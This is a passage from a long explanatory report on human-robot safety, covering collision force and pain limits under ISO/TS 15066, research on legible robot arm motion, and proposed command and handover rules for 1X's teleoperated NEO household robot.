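The force limit is the same in every row, but the arm may hit a free hand at more than twice the speed allowed for a chest. The hand is stiffer than the chest, but it is so light that the arm easily pushes it aside. If the bench stops the hand from moving away, the hand behaves as if it had infinite mass, and the permitted speed falls by three quarters. If the first impact also had to stay below the 140 N clamping limit, the permitted speed would be only 0.16 metres per second.

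The estimate of the robot's mass is crude, because an arm's resistance to being pushed depends on its posture and the direction of the push. Zanella and colleagues note that the estimate is often too cautious but can be too low in some postures. If the 10 kg arm behaved like a 20 kg one, the speed limit would barely change for a free hand, from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, but would fall from 0.63 to 0.48 metres per second for the chest.

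DGUV wants measurements of the actual installation. Engineers fix a sensor with a spring and a damping pad where contact is likely, run the arm into it, and record force and pressure. If either is too high, they reduce the speed or force settings. If the pressure is still too high, they change the design, for example by adding padding. They have to measure again after changes such as a new program.

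Padding can raise the permitted speed. In the tests with soft skins, the standard's formula allowed 0.13 metres per second for clamping. With a pressure-sensing skin that triggered the emergency stop, the arm could move at 0.45 metres per second and still meet the limits. A faster reaction to the collision also helps, because the arm presses for less time.

### A clamp that lasts a fraction of a second

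Many modern arms back away when they detect a collision. If an arm traps a hand against the bench and retreats within a fifth of a second, the hand cannot move away, but the contact is brief. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 contradicts itself on how to classify such contact. It first defines the two types of contact by whether the body part can move, but later adds how long the force lasts. They quote guidance from TÜV Austria, a testing company, that treats contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards.

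A designer who treated the trapped hand as free would let the 10 kg arm move at 1.36 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts a peak force of nearly 1,180 N on a hand that cannot move, more than four times the limit. Backing the arm away quickly would shorten the clamping but would not prevent this first peak, which occurs within a few hundredths of a second.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the different interpretations on four commercial arms and concluded that people could apply the specification incorrectly. They consider it most realistic to treat the hand as trapped and its mass as infinite. Zanella and colleagues recommend the same, and the physics supports this. IBF Solutions describes the 2025 standard as separating the two types of contact by whether the person can get away, which also favors the safer interpretation.

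### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits and the force limits have different origins. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pressure at which 100 adults began to feel pain. They tested 29 points on the body, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, they held each volunteer still with equipment such as vacuum mattresses while an algometer pressed on the chosen point.

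The limit for each point is the pressure at which three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain (the third quartile of the results), so a robot that stays within the standard can still cause most people slight pain.

The force limits come from an IFA review of 180 publications. They mark the onset of injuries less severe than level 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The limits are doubled for brief impacts because the literature suggests a factor of at least two. A later DGUV report acknowledges that nobody had verified these limits in experiments with people, and proposes replacements based on tests with more than 100 volunteers.

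In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a 13 kg pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, who were free to move with the blow. The speed started at 0.8 metres per second and rose by 0.1 with each blow until the man reported pain or it reached 2 metres per second. The researchers struck the men with a rounded metal cylinder and a wedge with a narrower edge.

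| Body part | Standard's impact limit | Pain threshold, cylinder | Pain threshold, wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N |

The thresholds in the table are again third quartiles, and all four are below the standard's limits. Han and colleagues also cite an earlier study that strapped the body parts down, used a smaller contact surface, and found thresholds of only 115 N for the upper arm and 204 N for the thigh. A single force limit for each body region is hard to defend when results vary this much with the shape of the object.

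The force needed to cause pain does not always increase with contact size. For *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026), Lucas, Behrens and colleagues used an algometer to press square metal blocks of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with a block 7 mm wide, 64 N with one 14 mm wide and 32 N with one 24 mm wide. The researchers had not expected the middle size to need the most force. When they numbed the skin with a cream, the men tolerated more force from the small and large blocks but not from the middle one. The researchers suspect that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue as the block gets larger, but they have not explained the mechanism.

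### Pain and injury

One objection to using pain as the measure is that it starts well before injury. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which injury took about three times as much force as slight pain. Han and colleagues found reddened skin in two cases and no bruises, and they note that the current limits may make robots too slow to be useful. Some researchers are therefore looking at higher thresholds, such as the most pain a person can bear.

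One reason to keep pain as the measure is that a volunteer can stop a test when it starts to hurt, whereas finding the onset of injury means injuring people. Lucas and colleagues also say that nobody has fully explained how pain relates to injury, so a fixed factor of three is uncertain. The force limits also leave less unused margin than the objection suggests, because they are already above the forces at which pain began in these tests. The standard allows 150 N when a robot clamps an upper arm, more than twice the average of 64 N at which the middle block began to hurt.

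### Sharp tools

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

The pressure limits suggest that an arm holding a blade is not safe if the blade can touch anyone. A blade edge 30 mm long and 0.1 mm wide has an area of 0.03 cm², so a permitted force of 140 N would produce about 4,700 N/cm², more than fifteen times the highest limit for the hand. The arm could press with no more than 9 N to stay within that limit. The pain studies used blunt objects, so they cannot show that this would prevent a cut. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and says designers should avoid sharp contact in all cases.

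The designer therefore has to cover the blade, keep people away from it or choose another tool. DGUV also considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of work, because their weight and edges usually make contact exceed the limits. Under the 2025 rule, only a whole application can be collaborative, so the assessment has to include whatever the arm is holding.

### The head

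A limit on force does little to protect the eyes or throat. DGUV says that the layout should generally rule out contact with the head, even if people misuse the installation in foreseeable ways. If designers cannot fully rule it out, they have to minimize such contact and measure it. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed.

People lean over a bench to see what the robot is doing, which can put their heads in the arm's path. If the head were against something solid, the 65 N limit for the face would restrict a 10 kg arm to 7.5 cm per second. Instead of slowing the arm that much, designers restrict where it can go, keep its large movements low over the table, or put up a transparent guard. These measures protect the head only if the designer has correctly predicted where it will be. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machinery in general, gives limits only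 for the body up to the shoulders.

### Children and frail people

The volunteers were healthy adults, and many of the studies included no women. Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, 2019), and Han, Park and colleagues tested 40 men (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 2022). Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that older people feel pain at lower pressures and that young women tend to have lower pain thresholds than men of the same age.

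The usual reply to this objection is that the limits apply only to workplaces. ISO 10218-2, like the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, excludes homes, public places and anywhere "non-working adults" have access (ISO, 2025). DGUV also asks employers to consider the operator's state of health and to keep other people out of the shared area. This answers the objection for children, who should not be near the bench, but is less convincing for older workers and women, who do work there. Contact within a limit based mainly on young men may hurt them more than intended.

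A manufacturer also cannot simply apply the limits to a home robot. The formula would still work for a child, but it would need force limits that none of these studies measured. The layout would have to change too, because an arm that stays safely below an adult's head may be level with a child's face.

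## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects: motion people can read

Two people clearing a table rarely grab the same cup, because each can usually see which one the other is reaching for. Someone sharing a table with a robot arm also has to work out what it is reaching for. If the arm starts moving towards two cups standing side by side, the person should know which one it will take before reaching for the other. A correct early guess can prevent a collision that force limits would only make less harmful.

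Much later work builds on the definitions and formulas that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa gave in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer the goal early and correctly.

These two properties can conflict. Someone who knows the arm is reaching for the right-hand cup expects it to go straight there. But if the cups are close together, straight paths to either one start out almost the same. Swinging wide to the right makes the goal clear early, but an observer who already knew the goal would see a pointless detour.

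### How an observer guesses the goal

The formulas assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost C measures how inefficient a movement is. For reaching across a table, the researchers used half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement:

C = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

For a movement of fixed duration, this cost is lowest when the arm goes straight to the goal at a steady speed. Detours and bursts of speed raise it. An observer who knows the goal assigns each possible path a probability proportional to e^(−C), so the lowest-cost path is the most predictable.

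An observer who does not know the goal has to reason backwards from the movement. Suppose the arm started at S and has reached Q. For each possible goal G, V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the arm moved. The probability of the goal given the path so far is then:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The exponent is how much the cost of reaching G has fallen since the arm set off. If that cost has fallen a lot for the right-hand cup and only slightly for the left-hand cup, the observer should infer that the arm is probably reaching for the right-hand cup. The full formula also contains the cost of the path so far, but this is the same for every goal and cancels out.

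The legibility score is the average probability of the correct goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(correct goal | path so far) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that a correct guess counts most at the start and not at all at the end.

### Two paths to the same object

Suppose two objects stand 60 cm in front of the gripper, one 15 cm to the right of centre and the other 15 cm to the left. The arm is reaching for the one on the right, but the observer doesn't know this in advance. A direct path runs straight to the object. A bent path swings right early, goes slightly farther right than the object, and comes back.

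Distances are in units of 10 cm and the whole movement lasts one unit of time, so the lowest-cost path over a distance D has a cost of D²/2. The forward distance cancels out because the objects are equally far ahead. When the gripper is x units to the right of centre, the probability that it is reaching for the right-hand object is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−3x)). The table gives this probability at three moments and weights each by the time remaining.

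| Movement completed | Weight | Direct path: distance right of centre | Direct path: probability of correct object | Bent path: distance right of centre | Bent path: probability of correct object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 3.75 cm | 75% | 9 cm | 94% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.5 cm | 90% | 15 cm | 99% |
| 75% | 1 | 11.25 cm | 97% | 17 cm | 99% |
| Weighted average | | | 0.84 | | 0.96 |

The bent path is more legible than the direct path but less predictable. It is only about 2 cm longer, and nearly all of its advantage in legibility comes in the first half. Its cost is 20.5 units, against 19.1 for the direct path, so an observer who knew the goal would consider it only about a quarter as likely (e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.25).

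The percentages are only illustrative, because the choice of units affects how sure the observer becomes. But the spacing of the objects matters in any units. If the objects were 10 cm apart instead of 30, an observer watching the direct path would be only 56% sure of the target at the halfway point, and the arm would have to exaggerate its motion more to make its target clear.

### Testing the formulas on people

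In the 2013 study, people watched videos of a robot arm or a simple moving point heading towards one of two objects, and stopped each video as soon as they felt confident about the goal. Movements with a higher legibility score were easier for people to read, and the experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. People also disagreed about what counts as efficient for a robot arm, which is a problem for a method that starts from a single measure of efficiency.

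The formula also does not limit exaggeration. In the worked example, moving further right always raises the probability assigned to the right-hand object. An arm that swung out a full metre would score almost perfectly, although a real observer might think it was broken. The formula compares only the two objects, so it ignores the possibility that the arm is reaching for neither.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by putting a ceiling on the cost C. They recruited 320 people online and showed each of them one of seven versions of a slow video in which a point moved towards one of two goals. Of the 320, 297 gave usable answers. One version showed the direct path, and the other six had cost ceilings of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

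With a ceiling of 20 or more, people recognised the goal significantly better than with the direct path, and they did best at 40. Performance did not fall significantly above 40, although the researchers had expected it to. With the highest ceiling, people either guessed at the start or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

Ninety people were therefore shown only the first half of the movement. Their accuracy and confidence in guessing the goal were higher at an exaggeration level of 40 than on the direct path or at 320. People who saw the most exaggerated version were also more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

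Exaggerated motion can surprise people, as critics of legible motion might expect, but moderate exaggeration helps them infer the goal. The ceiling of 40 applies to a point on a screen and can't be used as a setting for a real arm. Dragan and Srinivasa say that nobody knows what cost function matches people's expectations of an arm with many joints.

Exaggerating the motion can also reduce clearance. In one example, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than the predictable one, because that showed sooner which object the arm was reaching for. If the obstacle were somebody's forearm, the person could tell the goal sooner but would have less room. A designer who relies on separation distances therefore has to calculate them for the exaggerated path.

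### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 18 people worked beside a real robot, rather than only watching a video and guessing its goal. For each tea order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups and the person collected the ingredients that went with that colour. The sooner people recognised which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start.

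Each person worked with three kinds of motion that took equally long: functional, predictable and legible. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it often took a roundabout route. The main test was the third order, in which the cups stood close together and further from the robot.

People recognised which cup the robot was reaching for 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. The whole order also took less time for 15 people, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people recognised the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage because the direct path was already clear enough.

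Functional motion did much worse than either. The researchers had chosen the least legible of a small set of functional paths for each reach, so functional motion may usually be less confusing than it was here.

People rated legible and predictable motion as equally safe and comfortable. Most people kept working while the arm moved, even when it moved erratically, and they complained more about coordination than danger. The researchers suspect that being in a laboratory made people trust the robot too much. How safe people feel beside an arm is therefore weak evidence of whether they are safe.

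Asking people whether a robot is predictable can also mislead. Participants in the tea task tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some described it as direct or efficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people chose the movement that better matched their expectations, without having to guess a goal, and about 70% of their choices were for the predictable motion. The tea-task participants had apparently treated the motion that made their job easier as the one they would have expected.

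### When the score and the observer disagree

Researchers have since proposed other legibility scores, usually testing each on paths designed to score well on it. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead compared ten scores on the same hand-made movements. They filmed a real arm making eight movements towards one of three objects and recruited 640 people to guess the goal from clips that stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a movement. They measured each clip's legibility by the share of correct guesses.

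Most scores had only a medium correlation with this measure, around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean ranking the clips exactly as people did. Some correlations were negative because the scores penalised long paths. Clips that showed more of a movement had longer paths but were also easier to read, so the penalty lowered the scores of the easier clips. The only score that closely matched people's guesses used those guesses as an input, so it takes a lot of work to calculate.

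In a second test, 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but most of the scores did not account for it. The 2013 score also rated the straight movement as more legible than the other one, contrary to people's guesses. This test used only two movements, so it shows that the score can be wrong but not how often.

In the worked example, someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table sees one object behind the other. From that angle, the arm's swing to the right looks like movement towards them, and they may find it hard to tell which object it is reaching for.

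Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything. Their method calculates legibility from a particular person's viewpoint, so the robot needs that person's location. A path that is clear to one person may still be ambiguous to a colleague across the table.

Another approach is to learn from people's guesses instead of assuming a cost function. In *SLOT-V* (2022), Wallkotter's group trained a neural network to predict which goal an observer would infer from a movement. Their experiments used a simulated arm and took the training labels from existing formulas, including the 2013 one. The results show that the network can imitate the formulas and work for new arrangements of objects, but not that it predicts people's guesses better than the formulas do.

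### A table with twenty objects

Workbenches usually hold more than two objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to watch real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row, and then for one of 20 objects crowded together. The arm paused partway, and people ranked the objects they thought it might be reaching for.

The researchers compared an existing legible planner with their own, which pulls the gripper towards the target and pushes it away from other objects. With five objects, the planners did about equally well. With 20, people's guesses were significantly further from the correct object under both planners, but the new planner did better.

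Part of this drop is due to chance, since someone guessing at random is right one time in five with five objects and one time in 20 with 20. Crowding also limits how clearly any path can show the target. Dragan and Srinivasa show that when the target stands between two other objects, the direct path is already the most legible, because bending it either way points towards a neighbour. In a crowded tray, most objects have neighbours on several sides.

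When Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues asked for suggestions, many people wanted smoother and straighter movements and found sharp turns confusing. Some disliked how the older planner made the arm hover above the table before dropping onto the object. The pauses in the experiment also confused people, so some of the complaints may be about the test rather than the planners. Clearing unneeded objects from the bench may make the arm's motion easier to read than improving its path would.

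### Seeing a mistake and letting it happen

An observer can understand a movement and still not act on it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to place coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong.

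The arm's planned movements would have succeeded either 25% or 75% of the time, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Each of the six combinations had ten participants. The researchers expected legible motion to help people predict failures, but they found no significant effect. The robot's competence did make a difference:

| | Robot that planned to succeed 25% of the time | Robot that planned to succeed 75% of the time |
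|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11% | 3% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2% | 10% |
| Path remaining at first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

With the less competent robot, people typically waited until it had almost finished to step in, even when its motion was legible. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an error-prone one the benefit of the doubt.

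Ten people per combination is too few to rule out a useful effect of legibility. The task may also have hidden an effect, because in half of the planned failures the arm was aiming at a spot near the correct hole, and an early swing cannot make a difference of a few centimetres obvious. Participants risked little by waiting, since the worst outcome was a misplaced shape. People might intervene sooner if the arm were heading for someone's hand. Even so, a safety argument that relies on people correcting an unreliable robot in time needs evidence that they do.

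### Arms that change their plans

The 2013 formulas treat a movement as one continuous path to a single goal. Many newer robots use a learned policy instead. The robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out part of it, checks its sensors again and replans. Diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise, are a common type of learned policy.

Researchers have begun to build legibility into these models. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, which steers a diffusion model towards legible motion. Someone has to set the strength of the steering by hand, and the method ignores how ambiguous the scene is. The newer method is meant to fit the style of motion to the surroundings, so that an arm would exaggerate its movement only where a direct path would leave its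 target unclear. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also aims to control how strongly a robot's motion expresses its intent.

A robot that replans often may change its goal partway through a motion, and the more legible the motion is, the more misleading a late change becomes. Suppose the arm in the worked example follows the bent path to the halfway point and then switches to the left-hand object. By then the observer is 99% sure that the arm is going to the right-hand object and may already be reaching for the left-hand one. On the direct path, the observer would have been less sure and perhaps more careful. A robot that moves legibly should therefore also avoid changing its goal without warning.

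Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot with an obvious goal can still move unpredictably if it jitters, replans abruptly or recovers from an error in a strange way. They recommend testing learned policies with blocked sensors and ambiguous human movements. When the robot is unsure, it should fall back on simple behaviour that people recognise, and yield or ask if its motion cannot make its intention clear.

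They also propose measures of legibility and predictability. The legibility measure has the same form as the 2013 score. The predictability measure is the average log probability, over all the steps of a movement, that a person would expect each step given the goal. The main change is that, instead of assuming a cost, researchers would estimate the probabilities from people's demonstrations of how the robot should move, then adjust them using the occasions when people stepped in to correct it.

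This could fix the weakest part of the original method, but each estimate has its own problem. An average can hide a single dangerous movement. If 199 steps each have a log probability of −1 and one sudden lunge has −20, the average only falls from −1 to about −1.1. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise this and want researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour separately.

People's corrections are also an uncertain guide to what they expect. Wang and colleagues found that people left more of a robot's mistakes uncorrected when it generally performed badly. An estimate that counts every uncorrected movement as expected could therefore overstate how predictable a poorly performing robot is. Pagliarani and colleagues call their estimates proxies and say that researchers need to check them against people's ability to anticipate the robot.

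### Lights, sounds and displays

A robot can also use light, text or sound to signal what it is about to do. A projector could put a ring of light around the object the arm will take, or draw the arm's planned path on the bench. A display could show the object's name, and a tone could sound just before the arm starts moving. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators.

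Unlike motion, a projected ring can single out one object among 20, even in the middle of a crowded tray, and it can appear before the arm moves. The arm can still take its direct path, so its motion can stay predictable. A sound can reach someone who is looking the other way, but a simple tone does not identify which object the arm will take.

Signals also have weaknesses that motion does not. People have to notice them and know what they mean, and a flashing blue lamp may mean different things on two robots. A person's arm can block a projection, and noise can drown out a tone. A signal can also be wrong. If the policy replans after the ring appears, the ring may mark one object while the arm reaches for another.

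Pagliarani and colleagues conclude that robots should communicate mainly through motion and use signals to clear up any remaining doubt. They also want robot makers to agree on common signals, much as countries have standardised traffic signals, so that people do not have to learn a new code for each machine. These design recommendations do not come from a trial that compared a lamp with a legible path. For a crowded tray, the case for a projected marker seems stronger than their general rule suggests, because there may be no path that identifies the target early.

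*But where are you going*, a paper about wheeled mobile robots in workplaces, also emphasizes motion, which its full title calls "what is most important" for robots that share real spaces with people. Its literature review notes that most earlier studies took place in laboratories or public spaces and that other factors may matter more in industry. The same caution applies to studies of robot arms, because a participant usually watches a few dozen movements at most, while a worker at a bench may see thousands.

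### Getting out of the way in time

The legibility experiments described above measured how soon people recognised the robot's goal, but not whether they could then move out of the arm's way. How much an earlier guess helps them do that depends on the arm's speed.

The direct path in the worked example is about 62 cm long. At 0.3 metres per second, the speed of the small bench arm in the earlier separation example, the movement takes about two seconds. The observer is 90% sure of the target after one second on the direct path and 94% sure after half a second on the bent one. In the extra half second, a person's hand moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 40 cm, far enough to leave the area around the object.

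At 1.36 metres per second, the speed that the contact model allowed for a free hand, the whole movement takes less than half a second. The bent path then gives the observer about an extra tenth of a second, but people typically need about a fifth of a second to begin responding to something they see. Legible motion can therefore help people avoid a slow arm but is little help with a fast one. These figures also assume that the person is watching the arm from the start, which someone pushing a cable into a housing is probably not doing.

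Knowing the goal also does not tell people where the rest of the machine will go. In the 1984 accident at a US die-casting plant, the rear end of the robot pinned the operator against a post. He could have known what the gripper was going to pick up and still have stood in the wrong place. Dragan and Srinivasa note that legibility for a whole arm has to account for the elbow's position as well as the gripper's, but most of the scores measure only the gripper's motion.

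A designer should not use an arm's legible motion to justify a higher speed or a smaller separation distance. Legible motion may make collisions less frequent, but the separation distance and force limits still have to protect someone who misreads the motion or does not look.

The robot can also share the work of avoiding collisions. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied an arm that adapted its movements to the person working next to it. They report that this significantly improved the fluency of the teamwork and the workers' satisfaction. An arm that plans around a person's hand can protect someone who isn't watching it, as long as its sensors have detected the hand.

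## A household robot with a remote operator: who is in command

A household robot may take commands from several people, some of them far away, as well as from its own program, whereas a robot arm at a workbench normally takes them from a single program. The Californian company 1X designed its humanoid, NEO, to do chores on its own and to let a remote employee take over those it cannot manage. When NEO lifts a bowl out of the sink, people in the kitchen may not know whether its software or the employee is moving its arm, or whose order would stop it.

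### What 1X has promised

NEO is about 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries in 2026. In early November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming", and OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that 1X plans to deliver it by December. The rules for remote operators therefore come mostly from announcements, and few households have experience with them.

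According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for any chore it doesn't know. In an early test by a Wall Street Journal reporter, however, NEO did none of the tasks autonomously, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026). A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, and it nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, according to the reporter's account in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025).

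Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has acknowledged that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning" (DroneXL, 2025). In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) doubts that any humanoid will soon do the laundry or load a dishwasher by itself. Control may therefore pass between the robot and a remote operator every day.

Owners choose in a phone app when operators can take control. Shapiro (2025) gives the most detailed account of the other rules in *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, an article written with ChatGPT's help. Shapiro writes that the owner must consent each time an operator connects, can end the session at any time, and can opt out of sharing data. Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology site, also reports that the owner has to accept remote access. But it quotes Børnich calling the purchase a "social contract" and saying,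 "If we don't get your data, we can't improve the product."

Some limits apply to the operator as well. According to DroneXL, the owner can put rooms off limits and software blurs faces. Shapiro reports that 1X has disabled cooking for safety.

Buyers cannot yet hold the company to much of this. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the product information on the website is not a warranty. The pre-order terms do not mention operator sessions, and customers see the full terms of sale only when they buy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with visitors to the website and does not mention the robot's cameras.

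The promises also concern the owner, who may not be in the room. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. An owner at work could steer the robot around a kitchen where a grandparent or a cleaner is standing, without that person's agreement.

### An order of priority

At least four parties can give NEO commands or override them: the people in the home, a remote operator, the robot's own policy, and whatever safety controller limits its force and speed. The launch announcement does not rank them, but they can be ranked by the information each has and how serious its mistakes would be.

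The safety controller's limits should override any command, whoever is in charge. If an operator tries to swing the robot's arm through the place where a child is standing, the controller should block the movement. It should also block the movement if the owner commands it, because the owner cannot consent to an injury on the child's behalf.

A stop command from anyone present comes next, followed by the resident's permission, which determines when an operator may connect and which rooms and chores the session covers. Within those limits, the operator's commands override the onboard policy, because the resident called the operator in to do a job the policy could not.

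A single ranking is still too simple, because the robot may have good reason to obey one kind of command from a person but not another. The table, which separates three kinds of command, is a proposal for a robot like NEO and does not describe 1X's software.

| Party | Stop the robot | Allow it to restart | Direct its movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor or child in the room | Yes | No | No |
| Responsible adult in the room | Yes | Yes, after checking the area | Yes |
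| Owner away from home | Yes | No, if anyone is at home | Only if the people at home agree |
| Remote operator | Yes | No | During an accepted session |
| Onboard policy | Yes | No | By default |
| Safety controller | Yes | No | Only to reduce a danger |

Every party in the table can stop the robot, but only one can restart it while people are at home. None of them can raise its force and speed limits. Changing those limits should require a new safety assessment by the manufacturer.

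### Why stopping needs less authority than restarting

Someone who shouts "stop" needs to know of only one danger, such as that the robot is about to step on the cat. Restarting a robot safely requires knowing that everyone is clear of it, which the co-worker who reset the robot in the December 2024 accident did not know. A remote operator may not know this either, because the robot's cameras may not show a toddler sitting behind its legs.

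The costs of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary stop delays the washing-up, whereas an ignored one may break somebody's wrist.

Children will probably stop the robot for fun, and the owner may be tempted to switch the stop function off. It would be better to make a false stop easy to recover from, so that the robot stands still with its load secure and an adult can restart it with a spoken command. A more serious problem is that stopping can itself hurt someone, such as a frail person leaning on the robot. The stop should be designed carefully for this reason, but the risk does not justify ignoring the person who asked for it.

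People who have never used the app must also be able to stop the robot. Voice is the obvious method, but Segal (2025), in *1X*, reports that a language model outside the robot interprets spoken commands, while the model that controls its movements runs on board. If "stop" were handled like "fold the towels", it would fail whenever the internet connection did. The robot should therefore recognise a few stop words by itself, and it needs a physical button for people who cannot speak or whom it cannot hear. Under safety, 1X lists the soft body, joints that cannot pinch, a head-injury score and low-inertia drives, but no stop button.

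### A handover in five steps

Suppose NEO is carrying a glass bowl to the dishwasher and finds the lower rack jammed. It needs help from a remote operator, and for a short time the robot and the operator will share responsibility for the bowl. For the handover to be safe, exactly one of them must be in control at every moment.

1. **Request.** The robot stops walking, puts the bowl on the counter if it can, and asks for help. The request should include the reason, what the robot is holding and how long it can wait. The resident gets a separate request for consent.
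2. **Awareness.** The operator looks at live pictures while the robot stays still. They need to find the people and pets in the room, check which areas are off limits, and see how long the connection's delay is. Because the cameras face forwards, the operator should also turn the robot's head before moving anything else.
3. **Acceptance.** The operator deliberately accepts control. Silence does not count, and neither does putting on the headset. If nobody accepts in time, the robot leaves the bowl on the counter and abandons the chore.
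4. **Transfer.** The robot stops taking movement commands from its policy and starts taking them from the operator. First, the operator's hands have to line up with the robot's. If they were 30 cm apart and the robot closed the gap in a tenth of a second, its hand would jump at an average of 3 metres per second.
5. **Confirmation.** The robot tells both the operator and the people in the room who now has control. The operator makes a small test movement and checks that the robot follows it. If the confirmation fails, the robot stays still until a new handover succeeds.

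Handing control back to the robot needs the same steps. An operator who has freed the rack might leave NEO leaning over the open door with one hand on a plate, a position its policy has never started from. Before the policy takes over, the robot should check that the policy can continue from there. If it can't, the operator should first move the robot to a position the policy can handle. An operator who relieves another at the end of a shift also has to look round the room before accepting control.

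### When people are wrong about who is in control

Mode confusion is a false belief about who or what is controlling a machine, or about what the machine will do in its current mode. When a household robot has a remote operator, both the resident and the operator can make this mistake.

A resident may think that an operator is watching when the robot is working on its own. This is probably the most dangerous mistake, because a parent might leave a toddler in the kitchen believing that a trained adult can see the child. The opposite mistake mainly threatens privacy, because a resident who thinks that only software is running may walk undressed in front of a stranger.

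An operator may believe the session has ended and put the hand controllers down on a desk. If the robot is still copying the controllers, its arms will drop too. An enabling device like the one factory workers hold when they teach a robot would prevent this.

NEO's main safeguard against confusion about who is controlling it is a pair of rings where its ears would be. They light up while remote control is active, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*, and Shapiro reports that they change colour. But 1X also uses the rings to show battery level and attention, and people may miss a light on the far side of the robot's head. A spoken sentence at each change of control would reach more people and not depend on a colour code.

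The word "control" can mislead because a remote operator may supervise the robot, move it directly, or do some of both. 1X describes its experts as people who "remotely supervise" NEO, but in the newspaper's demonstration the operator moved the robot directly. An operator might also guide the hands while the robot's software keeps it balanced, so the operator can decide where the bowl goes but cannot stop the robot from falling. A useful signal would therefore tell residents whether someone can see them and whether that person is moving the robot.

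Designers could test such signals by pausing the robot at random moments and asking people in the room who is in control. They need to score the answers separately for times when the robot is controlling itself and times when an operator is controlling it. If an operator controlled the robot 10% of the time, someone who always answered "the robot itself" would be right in about 90% of cases but would never detect the operator.

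### How long a person needs to take over

Most research on takeover time comes from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while a volunteer reads or plays a game, until an alarm signals the volunteer to take the wheel. Most people respond within a few seconds, but some need much longer. Their steering can also stay poor for a while after they take the wheel, because they are still working out what the traffic is doing.

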